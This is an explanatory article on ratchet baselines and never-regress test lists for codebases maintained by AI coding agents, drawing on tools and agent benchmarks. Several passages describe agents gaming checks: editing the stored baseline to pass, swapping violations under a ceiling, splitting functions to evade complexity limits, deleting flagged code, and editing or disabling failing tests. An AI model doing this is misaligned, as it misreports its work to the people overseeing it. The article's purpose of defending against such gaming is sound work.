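# Ratchet baselines for agent-maintained codebases and how to protect them from tampering

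## What is a ratchet baseline, and why use one with coding agents?

A ratchet baseline is a stored measurement of a codebase's current quality, which a project uses to stop later changes from making it worse. Suppose a codebase has 67 calls to a method that its developers want to stop using, but nobody has time to rewrite them all. Someone writes a short script that counts the calls and fails if it finds more than 67. The old calls can stay, but nobody can add a new one without removing an old one. The number 67 is the baseline. The rule that the count may not rise is the ratchet, named after the mechanism that lets a wheel turn in only one direction.

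The script is useful only if it runs at the right point in the process of changing code. A repository holds a project's files and their history, and a commit is one recorded set of changes to those files. An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, edit them and run commands on its own. A developer or agent usually offers commits as a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the shared version. The base is the accepted version that the change starts from, and the head is the version that includes the change. Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building the software and running automatic checks on every change. A check that blocks the merge when it fails is called a gate.

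Most ratchets measure the output of two kinds of check, linters and test suites. A linter reads source code without running it and reports violations, which are places where the code breaks a rule, for instance by declaring a variable that nothing uses. A suppression is a comment or file entry that tells the linter to ignore a violation. A test suite is the project's collection of automatic tests, each of which runs a piece of the code and checks the result. Coverage is the share of the code that the test suite runs.

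### Four parts and three update rules

Every ratchet has four parts: a measurement, a baseline, a comparison between the two, and an update rule that sets the baseline after a merge. In the opening case, the measurement is the count of calls, the baseline is 67, and the comparison checks whether the new count is above 67. The three main kinds of ratchet differ in what they store and how they update it. Below, b is a stored number, m is the same quantity measured on the head, L is a stored list of tests, and P is the set of tests that pass on the head.

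| Kind | Typical measurement | The change passes if | Baseline after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | number of linter warnings | m ≤ b | min(b, m) |
| Floor | test coverage | m ≥ b | max(b, m) |
| Never-regress list | which tests pass | every test in L is also in P | L plus the newly passing tests |

Suppose a pull request removes four of the 67 calls. The ceiling becomes min(67, 63) = 63, and a later change that brings the count to 64 fails, although it would have passed under the old ceiling. A developer on Hacker News described a team that did this with the total number of linter errors in an old project. The build failed if the count exceeded the stored number, and the stored number dropped whenever the count did. The total reached zero in about a year. A floor works in the opposite direction, rising when the measured value rises and never dropping. *Coverage ratchet*, a documentation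 page for the software project Bernstein, calls the project's stored coverage figure a high-water mark.

The min matters when a change gets around the gate. If the gate only lets through changes with m ≤ b, then min(b, m) is always m, and the script could store the latest count instead. But suppose an administrator forces through an urgent fix that brings the count to 70. A script that stores the latest count would accept 70 from then on, while the min rule keeps the ceiling at 67 and fails every later change until someone removes three calls or openly decides to raise the ceiling.

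A never-regress list is stricter than a count of passing tests. If a change breaks one old test and adds two new ones that pass, the count goes up by one, but the change still fails because a test on the list no longer passes. Automatic updates only add tests to the list, so a team that deletes a test on purpose has to take it off the list by hand. An approved entry called a retirement record documents the removal and the reason for it.

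All three update rules can only tighten the baseline, or make it stricter. Loosening it takes a decision, often by a code owner, a person or team whose approval the repository requires before specified files can change. The update rules also assume that the measurement settings stay the same. The same source files can yield 67 violations or 52 depending on the tool's version, the enabled rules, the excluded paths and the counting scripts. If a change alters these settings as well as the code, comparing the two counts shows very little about whether the code improved.

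*Ratchets in software development*, a 2021 essay by qntm, describes a counting script of this sort that also fails when the count is too low, with a message congratulating the developer and requesting a lower stored number. Without that failure, if someone removed seven calls and the stored number stayed at 67, the next seven new calls would pass unnoticed. Failing at 60 forces the developer to record the new number in the same pull request. It also catches a broken measurement. If someone renames a folder and the script suddenly finds no calls, a check that only enforced a maximum would keep passing.

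Some developers understandably dislike this, because the build fails for the person who improved the code. A team can avoid the problem by letting the CI system lower the number, as the team on Hacker News did, or by storing no number and comparing measurements of base and head.

### How a ratchet differs from a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold, such as no warnings or at least 80% coverage, stays the same whatever state the code is in. In *Keep the build clean*, Brodwall (2009) argued for always keeping the build free of warnings, so that he would not have to decide that a warning is irrelevant each time he saw it. If a kind of warning doesn't matter, he asks the team to change its warning policy. By 2010, failing a build over warnings was ordinary advice; *Continuous delivery* (Humble and Farley, 2010) listed it among its suggested practices.

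Fixed thresholds are hard to set for old code. DaedTech's *With Code Metrics, Trends are King* opens with a developer who builds an unfamiliar project and sees thousands of compiler warnings. A zero-warnings gate there would fail every change, including the ones that remove warnings. A gate at 5,000 would let a project with 3,000 warnings add 2,000 more. Similarly, an 80% coverage rule lets a codebase at 91% drop eleven points before anything fails. A ratchet starts at the code's current value, so a team can turn it on right away, and it leaves no room for the metric to get worse.

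A ratchet has no target, so its ceiling can stay at 67 for ten years. In *Continuous Code Improvement Using Ratcheting*, Greiner proposed a second rule, that each commit must also improve the code in at least one respect. Most ratchets omit this rule, understandably, because it would make an urgent one-line fix wait for unrelated tidying. The team on Hacker News only encouraged people to fix a few errors in files they were already editing. That voluntary work brought the count down to zero, and the ratchet kept new errors from undoing it. A ratchet whose ceiling has reached zero is the same as Brodwall's rule.

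### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a ratchet baseline is older than the name. In November 2012, developers on the mailing list of Katello, a Red Hat project, discussed capping their code-quality violations at the current figure, about 1,580, and failing the CI job if anyone added more. Weiss (2012), in *Proposal*, noted that a developer who broke the build could repair it by fixing somebody else's violation, and wasn't sure whether that was good or bad.

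*Ratchets & Levers* (Kaplan-Moss, 2016) used the one-way gear as a metaphor for security work, and the D programming language project later applied the word to a linter. *Driving Continuous Improvement in D* (Stouffer, 2 June 2018) explains the term with a socket wrench, which the hand moves back and forth while the bolt turns only one way. The maintainers of D's standard library ran their linter one check at a time and listed every file that failed as exempt from that check. On later pull requests, the linter warned only about files outside the list. When a maintainer fixed an exempt file, they removed it from the list, and the linter checked it from then on. Stouffer reports that the number of public symbols without a code example fell from 624 to 328 between one release of the library and the date of the post. The baseline here is a list of files that only gets shorter. It is coarser than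 a count of violations, because an exempt file can gain more violations of the same kind without any warning.

The idea is older than qntm's 2021 essay, although that is the version people link to, and the documentation of *Ratchets*, a recent tool from Imbue, credits the essay as the origin. The word stayed in modest use afterwards. LeadDev's *Introducing quality ratchets* (2022) recommended the technique to engineers responsible for systems too large to fix all at once, and matklad used the word in the title of *Of Rats and Ratchets* (2024). Around late January 2026, someone at Imbue, which runs coding agents, reposted the essay to Hacker News, where the thread, *Ratchets in software development*, had 114 points by early February. The poster said that the agents' code had improved once the company built its workflow around ratchets.

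Other recent ratchets are designed for the same users. According to its one-line description, *code-baseline*, a checker with a built-in ratchet rule, enforces architectural decisions "AI coding tools keep ignoring". Forestwalk, a company whose agents write code for its product, puts ceilings on properties such as file size, the number of dependencies and the size of the program that browsers download. Each ceiling starts at the current value (837 kB in its example), and the check flags a pull request that would raise it unduly, for example because an agent added an unnecessary dependency.

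### Why a gate and not an instruction

Written instructions are the obvious alternative to a ratchet, but agents can ignore them. Most coding agents read instruction files from the repository, so it is easy to add a line such as "do not add calls to the old method". DAPLab's *vibe coding needs policy enforcement* (2026), a post from a Columbia University research group, reports that agents using two popular sets of rule and memory files skipped steps of their own plans and ignored conventions stated in the files. According to the post, this happens because such files "just add text". Most of its remedies also add text that an agent can ignore, such as a written plan that the agent must tick off and relevant rules placed at the top of each prompt.

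*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examines logging in 4,550 pull requests by agents and 3,276 by humans across 81 open-source repositories. Logging means having a program write messages about what it is doing so that people can diagnose failures later. Agents failed to comply with explicit logging requests 67% of the time. They did no better with more detailed requests, following three of the eleven that named specific files, log levels or frameworks. Logging changed in 14.8% of pull requests with a logging instruction and 20.8% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

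The 67% figure is uncertain because it is based on very few instructions. Only 61 pull requests came with any logging instruction. In 15 of these, the instruction was in the issue, the written task description linked to the pull request, and agents failed to comply in ten, which matches the 67%. In the other 46, the instruction was in an instruction file. Agents complied in three of the 36 such cases that asked for logging, but some of those agents may never have seen the file. The models were also from the generation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which is now old.

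The study's requests also differ from a ratchet's rule, because most of them asked agents to add or change something, whereas a ceiling forbids something. The closest thing to a prohibition in the instruction files was one project's rule to remove debugging statements before committing. Agents complied in ten cases out of ten, though Ouatiti and colleagues point out that they may never have written any such statements. The study is decent evidence that written instructions are unreliable, but a poor guide to how often a current model would break a rule like "add no more of these".

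The case for a gate doesn't depend on the exact rate, though. Suppose an agent has 500 pull requests a year in which it could break the rule about the old method, and it follows the rule in 98% of them. That is ten new calls a year, each of which a reviewer has to notice. With a ceiling in place, the agent still slips ten times, but each slip fails the check, and the agent gets an error message while it is still working on the change. Ouatiti and colleagues also recommend linters and CI checks that agents must pass before they submit. They cite a study by He and colleagues of projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Development activity rose three- to fivefold and then fell back, but a 30% rise in linter-style warnings persisted. Reviewers who face that much more code will struggle to count calls by eye.

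The surrounding code may matter more to an agent than the instruction does. In the logging study, agents largely matched the humans in the same repository in how long their log messages were and where they placed them, while explicit requests had no visible effect. If agents do pick up their habits from the code around them, which the study did not test directly, then each of the 67 old calls is an example to copy that contradicts the instruction file. A gate can block a new call even if the agent copies those examples.

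The evidence that ratchets improve the code agents write is thinner, and is mostly testimony like the Imbue employee's. Imbue's design document, *Ratchets Architecture*, describes the intended mechanism as a fast, deterministic check whose output an agent can parse, so that the agent can run it, read the failure and try again without waiting for a person. This is plausible, but it also means that the agent sees the failure before any human does, and has permission to edit files. If the number 67 is in one of those files, changing it to 68 is the quickest way to pass the check.

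## How does a ceiling on warnings work, and what can slip under it?

Even if nobody edits the stored number, a ceiling lets a new violation through when the same change removes an old one, because the count stays the same. How easily this happens depends on whether the baseline holds one number for the whole codebase, one for each directory or file, or a separate entry for every violation.

### What the baseline counts

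The simplest ceiling is a single total. A script by the Android Open Source Project (2023), which cites qntm's essay, allows 28 uses of the TypeScript type `any` and 4 calls to `RUN_METRIC` in the source folder of a user interface. The type `any` switches off type checking for a value, so mistakes with it only show up when the program runs. The developers forbid the type with a linter rule, and the script counts the comments that suppress the rule for the next line. Searching for the word "any" would give a useless number because it also occurs in ordinary comments. The script misses other forms of suppression, so a developer or agent can get around the ceiling with, for example, a comment that turns the rule off for a whole file.

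Imbue's tool keeps a separate count for each rule and directory. The design specification of Ratchets gives an example with `unwrap`, a Rust method that takes the value out of a result and crashes the program if the result is an error. The example allows 15 calls in `src/legacy`, 7 in `src/legacy/parser`, 50 in `tests` and none anywhere else. *Ratchets Architecture* explains that the calls in a file count toward the nearest listed directory above it, so a call in the parser folder uses one of the 7 and none of the 15. A new folder outside the listed ones has a limit of zero.

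ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* describes a command in ESLint, a popular linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, that records how many times each file breaks each rule in `eslint-suppressions.json`. Later runs don't report those violations unless a file exceeds its count for that rule. Notion, which makes software for notes and project planning, has a similar system. Sardesai and Teton-Landis, in *How we evolve code*, call its baseline the ratchet file, and each line gives a file, a rule and the number of errors allowed. Unlike ESLint's system, Notion's displays the tolerated errors as warnings, so someone editing an old file still sees what is wrong with it.

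The finest-grained baselines track each violation separately. *eslint-plugin-rebase*, an add-on for ESLint, stores the text of every offending line. If a change adds or edits a line so that it breaks the rule in a new way, the check fails because the new text isn't on the list, even if the file has fewer violations than before.

Suppose file A breaks a rule three times and file B breaks it twice. The table shows what each baseline stores and whether it accepts two kinds of swap.

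| Unit | What the baseline stores | Fix one in A, add one in B | Fix one in A, add a different one in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total | 5 | passes | passes |
| Directory | 5 if A and B share a listed directory, otherwise 3 and 2 | passes in a shared directory, otherwise fails | passes |
| File and rule | 3 for A, 2 for B | fails, because B now has 3 | passes |
| Site | five entries | fails | fails |

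ESLint's older `--max-warnings` option sets one limit for all warnings together, so a developer can fix an unused variable and add a call that runs arbitrary text as code without changing the total. A baseline that counts warnings separately for each rule catches the new call.

Some tools count warnings by a unit between the file and the site. PHPStan, a checker for the PHP language, stores each exact error message with its file and number of occurrences. One entry in PHPStan's *The Baseline* permits two anonymous functions in a file that import a variable called `$container` without using it. If someone fixes one of them and adds the same mistake with a different variable, the message changes and the check fails. TikTok's engineers tried matching messages for ESLint, but too many of its rules produce the same message every time.

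In Yang's *Bulk Suppressions*, each baseline entry names a rule, a file and a block of code such as `.Car.drive` (the method `drive` in the class `Car`). This specifies where violations are allowed more precisely than a file count does, but it doesn't limit their number. If `drive` already breaks the rule once, it can break it twenty times without failing the check. Yang accepts the missing limit because the problem is "inherently statistical", meaning that a few extra violations in old blocks matter little if the rest of the code stays clean.

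### The argument over counts

ESLint's developers discussed the swap problem before they built their suppression feature. *feat: Introduce a way to suppress violations* (softius, 2024) proposed one count per file and rule. In the comments, bradzacher objected that a file can change without its count changing. The example was a short function that prints to the console if a condition holds and otherwise returns 1. Swapping the two branches reverses the function's behavior, but it still contains one forbidden console call. bradzacher preferred to store the line and column of each violation, which causes more false alarms but misses less.

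Storing the text of the line would probably not help in this example either. The offending line is `console.log();` both before and after, and only its position has changed, so a baseline like that of *eslint-plugin-rebase* has nothing new to detect.

PHPStan's creator replied that counts had proved to be the right level of detail in nearly five years of use. Line numbers go out of date as soon as someone inserts a line higher up, and an error that disappears from one place in a file and appears in another has most likely just moved. The creator added that a tool could keep line numbers usable by storing the commit in which it recorded them and using later changes to work out where each line is now. That calculation takes more work as the baseline ages. softius also favored counts, describing the baseline as an agreement that a file may have a certain number of errors from a certain rule.

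Another participant, Humni, worked on a team that used the stricter method of matching exact lines on more than 30 projects. Most pull requests caused no trouble, but editing a line near the top of a file could expose all the old errors below it. Developers then changed the baseline "too much" because they didn't want to fix errors unrelated to their work. According to softius's discussion, Humni recommended counts, and the maintainers accepted the proposal in November 2024.

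That experience is the best argument for counts. When a check often fails for no good reason, people learn to update the baseline without looking, and then the check catches nothing. The claim that a swap is usually a move is weaker when agents write the code. An agent that has just failed the check is looking for any edit that makes it pass, while a person moving a block rarely thinks about the count.

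ESLint's output makes it easy to replace old violations with new ones without exceeding the ceiling. If a file had two violations of a rule and now has five, ESLint reports all five, because the count doesn't identify which three are new. An earlier draft would have hidden the first two it found and reported the rest, until a maintainer pointed out that it should report either all of them or none. Reporting all five is less misleading, but an agent can use the list to fix the two old violations and one of its own, keep its other two, and pass.

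How much this matters depends on the rule. If a team eventually wants to remove every call to an old method, it hardly matters which calls remain, so a count per file is enough. For a security rule, one new violation can be worse than ten old ones that somebody has already examined, so a per-site baseline is worth the false alarms.

Canva, the design software company, does without a stored number. It marks certain rules as "in migration" and reports their violations only in files that differ from the main branch, so anyone who edits a file has to fix all of that file's violations. This blocks swaps, but it turns a one-line repair in a file with 40 old violations into 41 edits. Those edits are tedious for a person and take an agent little effort, but someone still has to review the result.

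### Lowering the number after a fix

Fixing a violation leaves room under the ceiling for a new one until someone lowers the baseline. In Ratchets, lowering it takes a separate command, `tighten`. In the specification's sample output, a rule with 21 violations and an allowance of 23 passes.

Like qntm's script, other tools fail when the baseline allows more violations than the code contains. The Android script also prints the constant to change and its new value. PHPStan's *Error Identifier* describes an error for files with more or fewer occurrences than the baseline specifies. According to ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions*, the linter exits with an error when stored suppressions no longer match any violation, and the developer has to run it again with `--prune-suppressions`. ESLint (2025) added an option in version 9.28.0 to ignore these unused suppressions, evidently because some users found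 the error too strict. With that option on, the baseline can again allow more violations than the code contains.

Notion lowers the number automatically in a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs just before it records a commit. The open-source version of Notion's tool does so whenever a developer runs ESLint. In CI, according to Socket's *eslint-seatbelt*, the tool changes nothing and fails if the stored numbers don't match the code. This is the best of the three arrangements because the person who fixes a violation has nothing extra to do, and if the automatic step didn't run, the CI check catches the outdated number.

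The weakness of automatic tightening is that a misleading measurement can lower the ceiling too far. Some teams run a quick set of rules on developers' machines and leave the slow ones to CI. Because the slow rules are off in the quick run, they report no violations, and *eslint-seatbelt* would by default set their allowances to zero. CI would then fail on hundreds of old violations. The tool's `keepRules` setting lists the rules whose allowances should stay unchanged in such a run.

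Ratchets has a similar problem when a rule crashes. Its architecture document specifies that the tool logs a warning and treats the file as having zero violations. If someone runs `tighten` then, the baseline will presumably be set too low, which is annoying but soon obvious. The crash is more dangerous during an ordinary check, because the file can contain any number of new violations and still pass. A gate should therefore treat a crashed rule as a failure.

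### Two branches, one number

Agents often work in parallel, each on its own branch (a separate line of commits that someone later merges into the shared version). If two branches lower the same baseline, Git has to combine two versions of the baseline file.

Notion first kept its ratchet file in JSON, and developers who fixed unrelated errors at the same time ran into merge conflicts over commas and whitespace. Notion then switched to tab-separated lines, one for each combination of file and rule, so that fixes in different files usually change different lines. Sardesai and Teton-Landis write that this eliminated the conflicts. Socket's page for the open-source version says only that it minimises them, which must be right, because two branches that fix the same rule in the same file still change the same line. On Hacker News, a Notion developer wrote that the file had grown to more than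 a megabyte and was getting hard to manage.

Imbue resolves the conflict with a merge driver, a small program that Git calls to combine a particular kind of file. The driver reads the two branches' numbers for each rule and directory and keeps the smaller one:

merged baseline = min(ours, theirs)

Suppose the baseline is 10. One branch removes two violations and stores 8, and another removes three and stores 7. The merge driver keeps 7. If the branches removed different violations, only 5 remain, so two new ones can slip under the ceiling until someone runs `tighten`.

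The second error goes in the other direction. The baseline is again 10. One branch removes two violations and stores 8, while the other adds one with approval and stores 11. The driver keeps 8, but the merged code has 9 violations, so the check fails even though nobody broke a rule. The merge has discarded the approved increase, and someone has to raise the number again.

It is tempting to add up the changes instead:

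merged baseline = ours + theirs − base

This gives 8 + 7 − 10 = 5 in the first case and 8 + 11 − 10 = 9 in the second, both correct. But it assumes that the branches removed different violations. If both agents fixed the same two, each branch stores 8 and the formula gives 6, while 8 violations remain. The check then fails even though both clean-ups were good. The minimum gives 8, which is right. If both branches only remove violations, the merged code can't have more violations than the cleaner branch, so the minimum can leave slack but never causes a false failure. No formula based on these three numbers can be right in every case, because the correct count depends on which violations each branch removed, so the reliable method is to count again on the merged code.

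Counting again also catches a problem that no merge driver can detect. Suppose two agents each remove the same old violation and each add a different new one. Both branches still have 10 violations, so both pass, and neither changes the baseline file, so the driver never runs. The merged code has 11. A gate that tests each branch alone misses the increase, and the next person to open a pull request gets the failure. The gate should therefore run on the merged result before it becomes the shared version.

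The driver is also easy to leave out by accident. Imbue's instructions put one line in a tracked file and the rest in `.git/config`, which Git doesn't copy when cloning. An agent that starts each task in a fresh clone won't have the driver unless the setup script adds it. It will see an ordinary text conflict and may pick one of the two numbers.

### What agents do to the code under a ceiling

A ceiling changes how agents write code, not always for the better. The Imbue employee who reposted qntm's essay described background agents that look for unreasonable violations and try to fix them. Imbue's rules forbade both `unwrap` and `expect`, which does the same thing but adds a message chosen by the programmer to the crash. An early agent got stuck converting `expect` calls to `unwrap` and then back again.

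Separate counts at least expose this loop, because one count rises as the other falls. With one total for both methods, each conversion would have passed. But a failing check doesn't show the agent a better solution, such as returning the error to the calling code to handle. The error message is the obvious place for that advice.

Some evidence suggests that such advice helps. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler (2026) had agents rebuild an internal dashboard from scratch under ESLint limits on properties such as file length, function length and complexity. Custom error messages told the agent how to respond, and allowed it to raise a limit slightly if refactoring (restructuring the code without changing what it does) was unnecessary or impossible. The agent often raised the complexity limit, the only one without a custom message saying that an increase should be an absolute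 exception, and never raised the others. When Böckeler pressed the agent, it suggested good refactorings. This is one person's experience with one application, but adding the missing message takes only a few sentences.

The length limits led the agent to break long functions into smaller ones, and much of this was useful. But the dashboard's interface used React, a library for building pages from nested components, where each component passes data to the ones inside it as properties. As the agent split components, data had to go through more of them, and Böckeler saw components with "lots and lots of properties". Each component was within the length limit, but the code as a whole was becoming harder to follow. A limit on the number of arguments doesn't catch this, because a React component receives all its properties as a single object, which counts as one argument.

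An agent can do the same with complexity limits. A function's cyclomatic complexity is its number of branches plus one, where a branch is a point at which the function can take one of two paths. If the limit is 10, a function with 15 branches is over it, with a complexity of 16. An agent can split it into two functions with 7 and 8 branches, whose complexities are 8 and 9. The number of functions over the limit falls from one to zero, but the program has as many branches as before. Such a split sometimes makes the code clearer and sometimes just spreads one decision over two places. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), a study of how agents respond to complexity reports, accounts for this by reporting the number of branches separately and checking how much of the improvement remains when the researchers undo the splits. A team could similarly put a second ceiling on branches per thousand lines,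 though an agent can lower that figure too, by writing longer code.

Agents can also take a warning too seriously. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) examines how models respond to security alerts about the code they are writing. Human developers tend to ignore alerts they think are wrong, which at least leaves the code intact, but the models tended to obey the alerts. In one set of tasks, the program needed a network binding (the code that attaches a server to a network address), and the checking tool flagged it. The models removed the binding in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first.

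The study didn't test ratchets, and a ceiling is more lenient in one respect because it allows existing alerts. But a new alert still blocks the change even if it is a false alarm, and on another of the study's benchmarks, about half of the alerts on working programs were false alarms. An agent can clear the alert by deleting the flagged code, and only a test of the deleted feature would then fail.

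## How does a never-regress test list work, and how often do agents break one?

With a never-regress list, a change that deletes or breaks a tested feature fails the gate. Current models break working features often enough to make such a list worthwhile. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models sequences of 20 coding requests, and even the best model broke a passing test in 23% of its attempts.

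### Building and checking the list

The simplest version compares two runs of the test suite:

1. Run the suite on the base and record the identifier of every test that passes.
2. Run the suite on the head, with the same tool versions and settings.
3. Look up each recorded identifier in the results of the second run.
4. Block the change unless every recorded test is there and has the status "passed".

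An identifier must point to exactly one test. In pytest, a widely used Python test runner, it combines the file, the function and any parameters, as in `test_cart.py::test_total[EUR]`. The file is needed because another file may also contain a `test_total`. The parameters are needed because the same function may run once for each of ten currencies, and a change can break only the total in euros.

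The status has to be "passed" because a test can avoid failing without checking anything. A test runner may skip a test because the database it needs is missing, and a test that someone deleted or renamed doesn't appear in the results at all. In this example, no test fails on the head:

| Test | Base | Head | Does it block the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_login` | passed | passed | no |
| `test_refund` | passed | skipped | yes |
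| `test_invoice` | passed | missing | yes |
| `test_billing` | missing | passed | no, it is new |
| `test_export` | failed | passed | no |
| `test_search` | missing | passed | no, it is new |

The number of passing tests rises from three to four, so a gate that compared totals or only checked for failures would accept the change. But nobody knows whether refunds still work. Someone may have renamed `test_invoice` to `test_billing`, or deleted it and written an unrelated test. A script can't distinguish these cases by name, so it should block the change until someone approves the new name.

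The BOBA grader follows this rule by accepting only the literal status "passed", so a test that the agent's change leaves skipped, renamed or missing counts as broken. The grader also restores its own copies of the test files before each run, because an agent could otherwise empty a test and keep its name.

A total can still be a reasonable measure of progress. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts passing tests to measure how far an agent has moved a codebase from an old version toward a newer one. If the old version passes 100 of the tests and the newer one passes 150, an agent that gets to 110 scores (110 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.2. The score is the same whether the agent gained 10 tests and broke none, or gained 40 and broke 30. *SWE-CI* reports regressions (cases where a passing test stops passing) separately.

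### Why store the list

The four steps above build a new list for every change, so they have the same gap as a ceiling that stores the latest count. If someone overrides the gate and merges a change that breaks a test, that test already fails in the next base, so the next comparison doesn't require it to pass. A stored list still contains the test and blocks later changes until someone repairs the code or retires the test.

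Agents rarely repair regressions by accident. In BOBA, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a sequence ever passed again, depending on the model, and most of those repairs came within one or two requests.

The drawback is that the next agent gets blocked for a fault it didn't cause. BOBA's grader separates new failures from inherited ones by running the tests on both the code the agent received and the code it submitted. If a test passed on the first and fails on the second, the agent caused a regression. If an earlier request's test was already failing, the grader still requires it to pass, but records the failure as carried over. A team could list new and carried-over failures separately in the gate's output, so that the agent doesn't search its own change for a bug that was there before.

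### Pass-to-pass lists in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues from open-source Python projects, also uses a never-regress list. Each task has a fail-to-pass list of tests that the fix should make pass, and a pass-to-pass list of tests that already pass and must keep passing. Cuadron and Gupta count a median of 50 pass-to-pass tests per task in SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 tasks, and 98% of those tasks have at least one. In the public part of SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks need larger changes, only 49% of tasks have any. In the other 51%, an agent can break an old feature and still get full credit if the fail-to-pass tests pass.

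Benchmark builders know the correct solution, so they put a test on the pass-to-pass list only if it passes both before and after the developers' own change. This keeps out tests that the change rightly makes obsolete. A working project doesn't have the solution in advance, so its list will sometimes block a correct change. By the end of BOBA's 20-request sequences, the developers' own later work had overridden about a quarter of the tests added for earlier requests, so a team should expect to retire tests regularly.

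### Unreliable tests

An unreliable test, often called a flaky test, sometimes fails although the code is fine. It may depend on timing, on a network connection or on random input. If a list has n tests and each passes with probability p on a harmless change, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − pⁿ

as long as the failures are independent. Ten tests that each pass 99% of the time therefore block 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of harmless changes. With 1,000 tests that each pass 99.9% of the time, the figure is 63%. A list that grows automatically becomes less reliable as it grows, even if every test on it looks fine on its own.

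Requiring a test to pass several times in a row before adding it to the list keeps out some flaky tests, but many can still get through. A test that passes 90% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing ten runs in a row. Keeping out 95% of such tests takes 29 runs, and keeping out 95% of tests that pass 99% of the time takes 299.

Cuadron and Gupta ran each suite three times before and three times after the developers' change, so that a flaky test "cannot enter the contract". That claim is too strong, because a test that passes 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six runs. Their later checks found four sequences that gave different results in identical environments, which they dropped. They also froze the software versions and cut off the network, which removes some common causes of flakiness.

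Some flaky tests will get onto the list, so the gate also needs a way to handle their failures. Many teams rerun a failed test and accept a later pass. With three tries, a test that normally passes 99% of the time wrongly blocks about one change in a million. But if the agent introduces a fault that makes a feature fail half the time, the test still passes at least one of three tries 87.5% of the time, so the fault usually gets in.

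It is better to rerun the failed test on both versions. If it passes ten times out of ten on the base and five out of ten on the head, the change very probably caused the failures. If it fails about equally often on both, the test is flaky, and the team should take it off the list until someone fixes it. Reruns can be quick and cheap. The median check in BOBA took 16 to 17 seconds and cost an estimated tenth of a cent in computing time, though many of its projects are small.

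Occasional false alarms seem to do little harm to an agent's work. Cuadron and Gupta set up a supervisor that alerted the agent when its work had failed, then had it reject correct work at random. The work still passed after about 98% of these needless repair rounds. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed sequences by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the improvement from using the supervisor.

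So a false-alarm rate like the 9.6% above looks tolerable, at least for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the two models in that experiment. But those agents couldn't access the hidden tests that graded them. In an ordinary repository, an agent that can't explain a failure may edit or disable the test.

Checks that rely on an AI judge are noisier. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 32 web applications through ten requests each, while a second agent tried out every version in a browser. After each follow-up request, one of the second agent's five tests rechecked an earlier feature. Nukrai and colleagues point out that a failure on that test isn't necessarily a regression, because the feature may never have worked. A never-regress list avoids this ambiguity by including only tests that have passed before.

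The judge's own mistakes can still look like regressions. In its creators' comparison, the judging method agreed with human annotators 86% to 94% of the time. Suppose half of the disagreements are working features that the judge marks as broken. Then 3% to 7% of re-tests of a working feature fail wrongly, and the chance of at least one false regression over ten re-tests is between 26% and 52%. EvoWeb's judge runs on a newer model and may do better, but some apparent regressions in any such measurement are bound to be false. A team that adds browser checks like these to its list should require several failures before blocking a change.

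### How often agents break passing tests

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested seven agents on single changes, using 199 tasks in one numerical computing library. Claude Opus 4.7 broke existing tests in 16% of its patches, down from 27% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke them in 65% of its failed attempts, which works out to about 45% of all its patches.

These rates are probably higher than a typical project would get. Many operations in the library share compiler code, so one mistake can break a lot of tests. The task descriptions also told agents not to run the test suite, whereas a team with a gate would tell them to run it. In other projects too, though, a gate that runs only the agent's new tests can miss broken old ones. Such a gate would have accepted 19 of GPT-5.5's attempts in which every test the agent wrote passed but an old test broke.

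BOBA measures regressions over a longer period. Cuadron and Gupta reconstructed 280 sequences of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request, and never sees the tests that grade it. Each model tried each sequence eight times. The share of attempts in which a model broke a passing test at least once ranged from 22.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 42.8% for Kimi K3, with GPT-6 Astra at 35.1%.

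If the risk is the same at every request, these figures correspond to a regression in 1.3% to 2.8% of requests. A rate that low is easy to miss in review, but a project that merges 50 agent changes a week would get about one regression a week.

Cuadron and Gupta also had a model classify the 4,787 failed requests from each model's first attempts. It labeled 1,329 of them regressions, meaning the agent had broken existing behavior that the request didn't ask it to change. In 1,251 of these (94%), a protected test (one that had passed before the request) failed. In the other 78, only tests for the new request failed. The labels are rough, since two judge models agreed only 55% of the time in an earlier check. But the test results, which don't depend on a judge, give a similar total of 1,403 failed requests in which protected tests broke. In 1,153 of those, all the tests for the new request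 passed.

In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases, the agent damaged its own recent work by breaking a test for an earlier request in the same sequence. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (functions that wrap other functions) so that programmers could combine them. It searched the project's history for compatibility requirements and found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit". It concluded that there was nothing to preserve and redesigned them. But that commit was its own work from an earlier request, and two of that request's tests then failed.

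A list fixed at the start would probably have missed most of these regressions, so new tests need to be added quickly. A long trial period to screen out flaky tests would delay this. The best compromise is to run a new test many times on the day it arrives, rather than wait for it to pass with each of the next ten changes.

The projects' developers wrote BOBA's tests, but agents will write most of the new tests in an agent-maintained codebase. When four models wrote test suites from BOBA's task descriptions, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of those suites. Many of the tests evidently checked for details that the task didn't require. If a test like that joins the list, a later change may fail for altering those details even though it is correct. A person should therefore review new tests before they become protected, or at least those for important features.

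Agents did much worse on SWE-CI, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. In each of its 100 tasks, two agents try to bring an old version of a project up to a newer one, on average 233 days of development later. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, the other changes the code, and they repeat this for up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a passing test at any point. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

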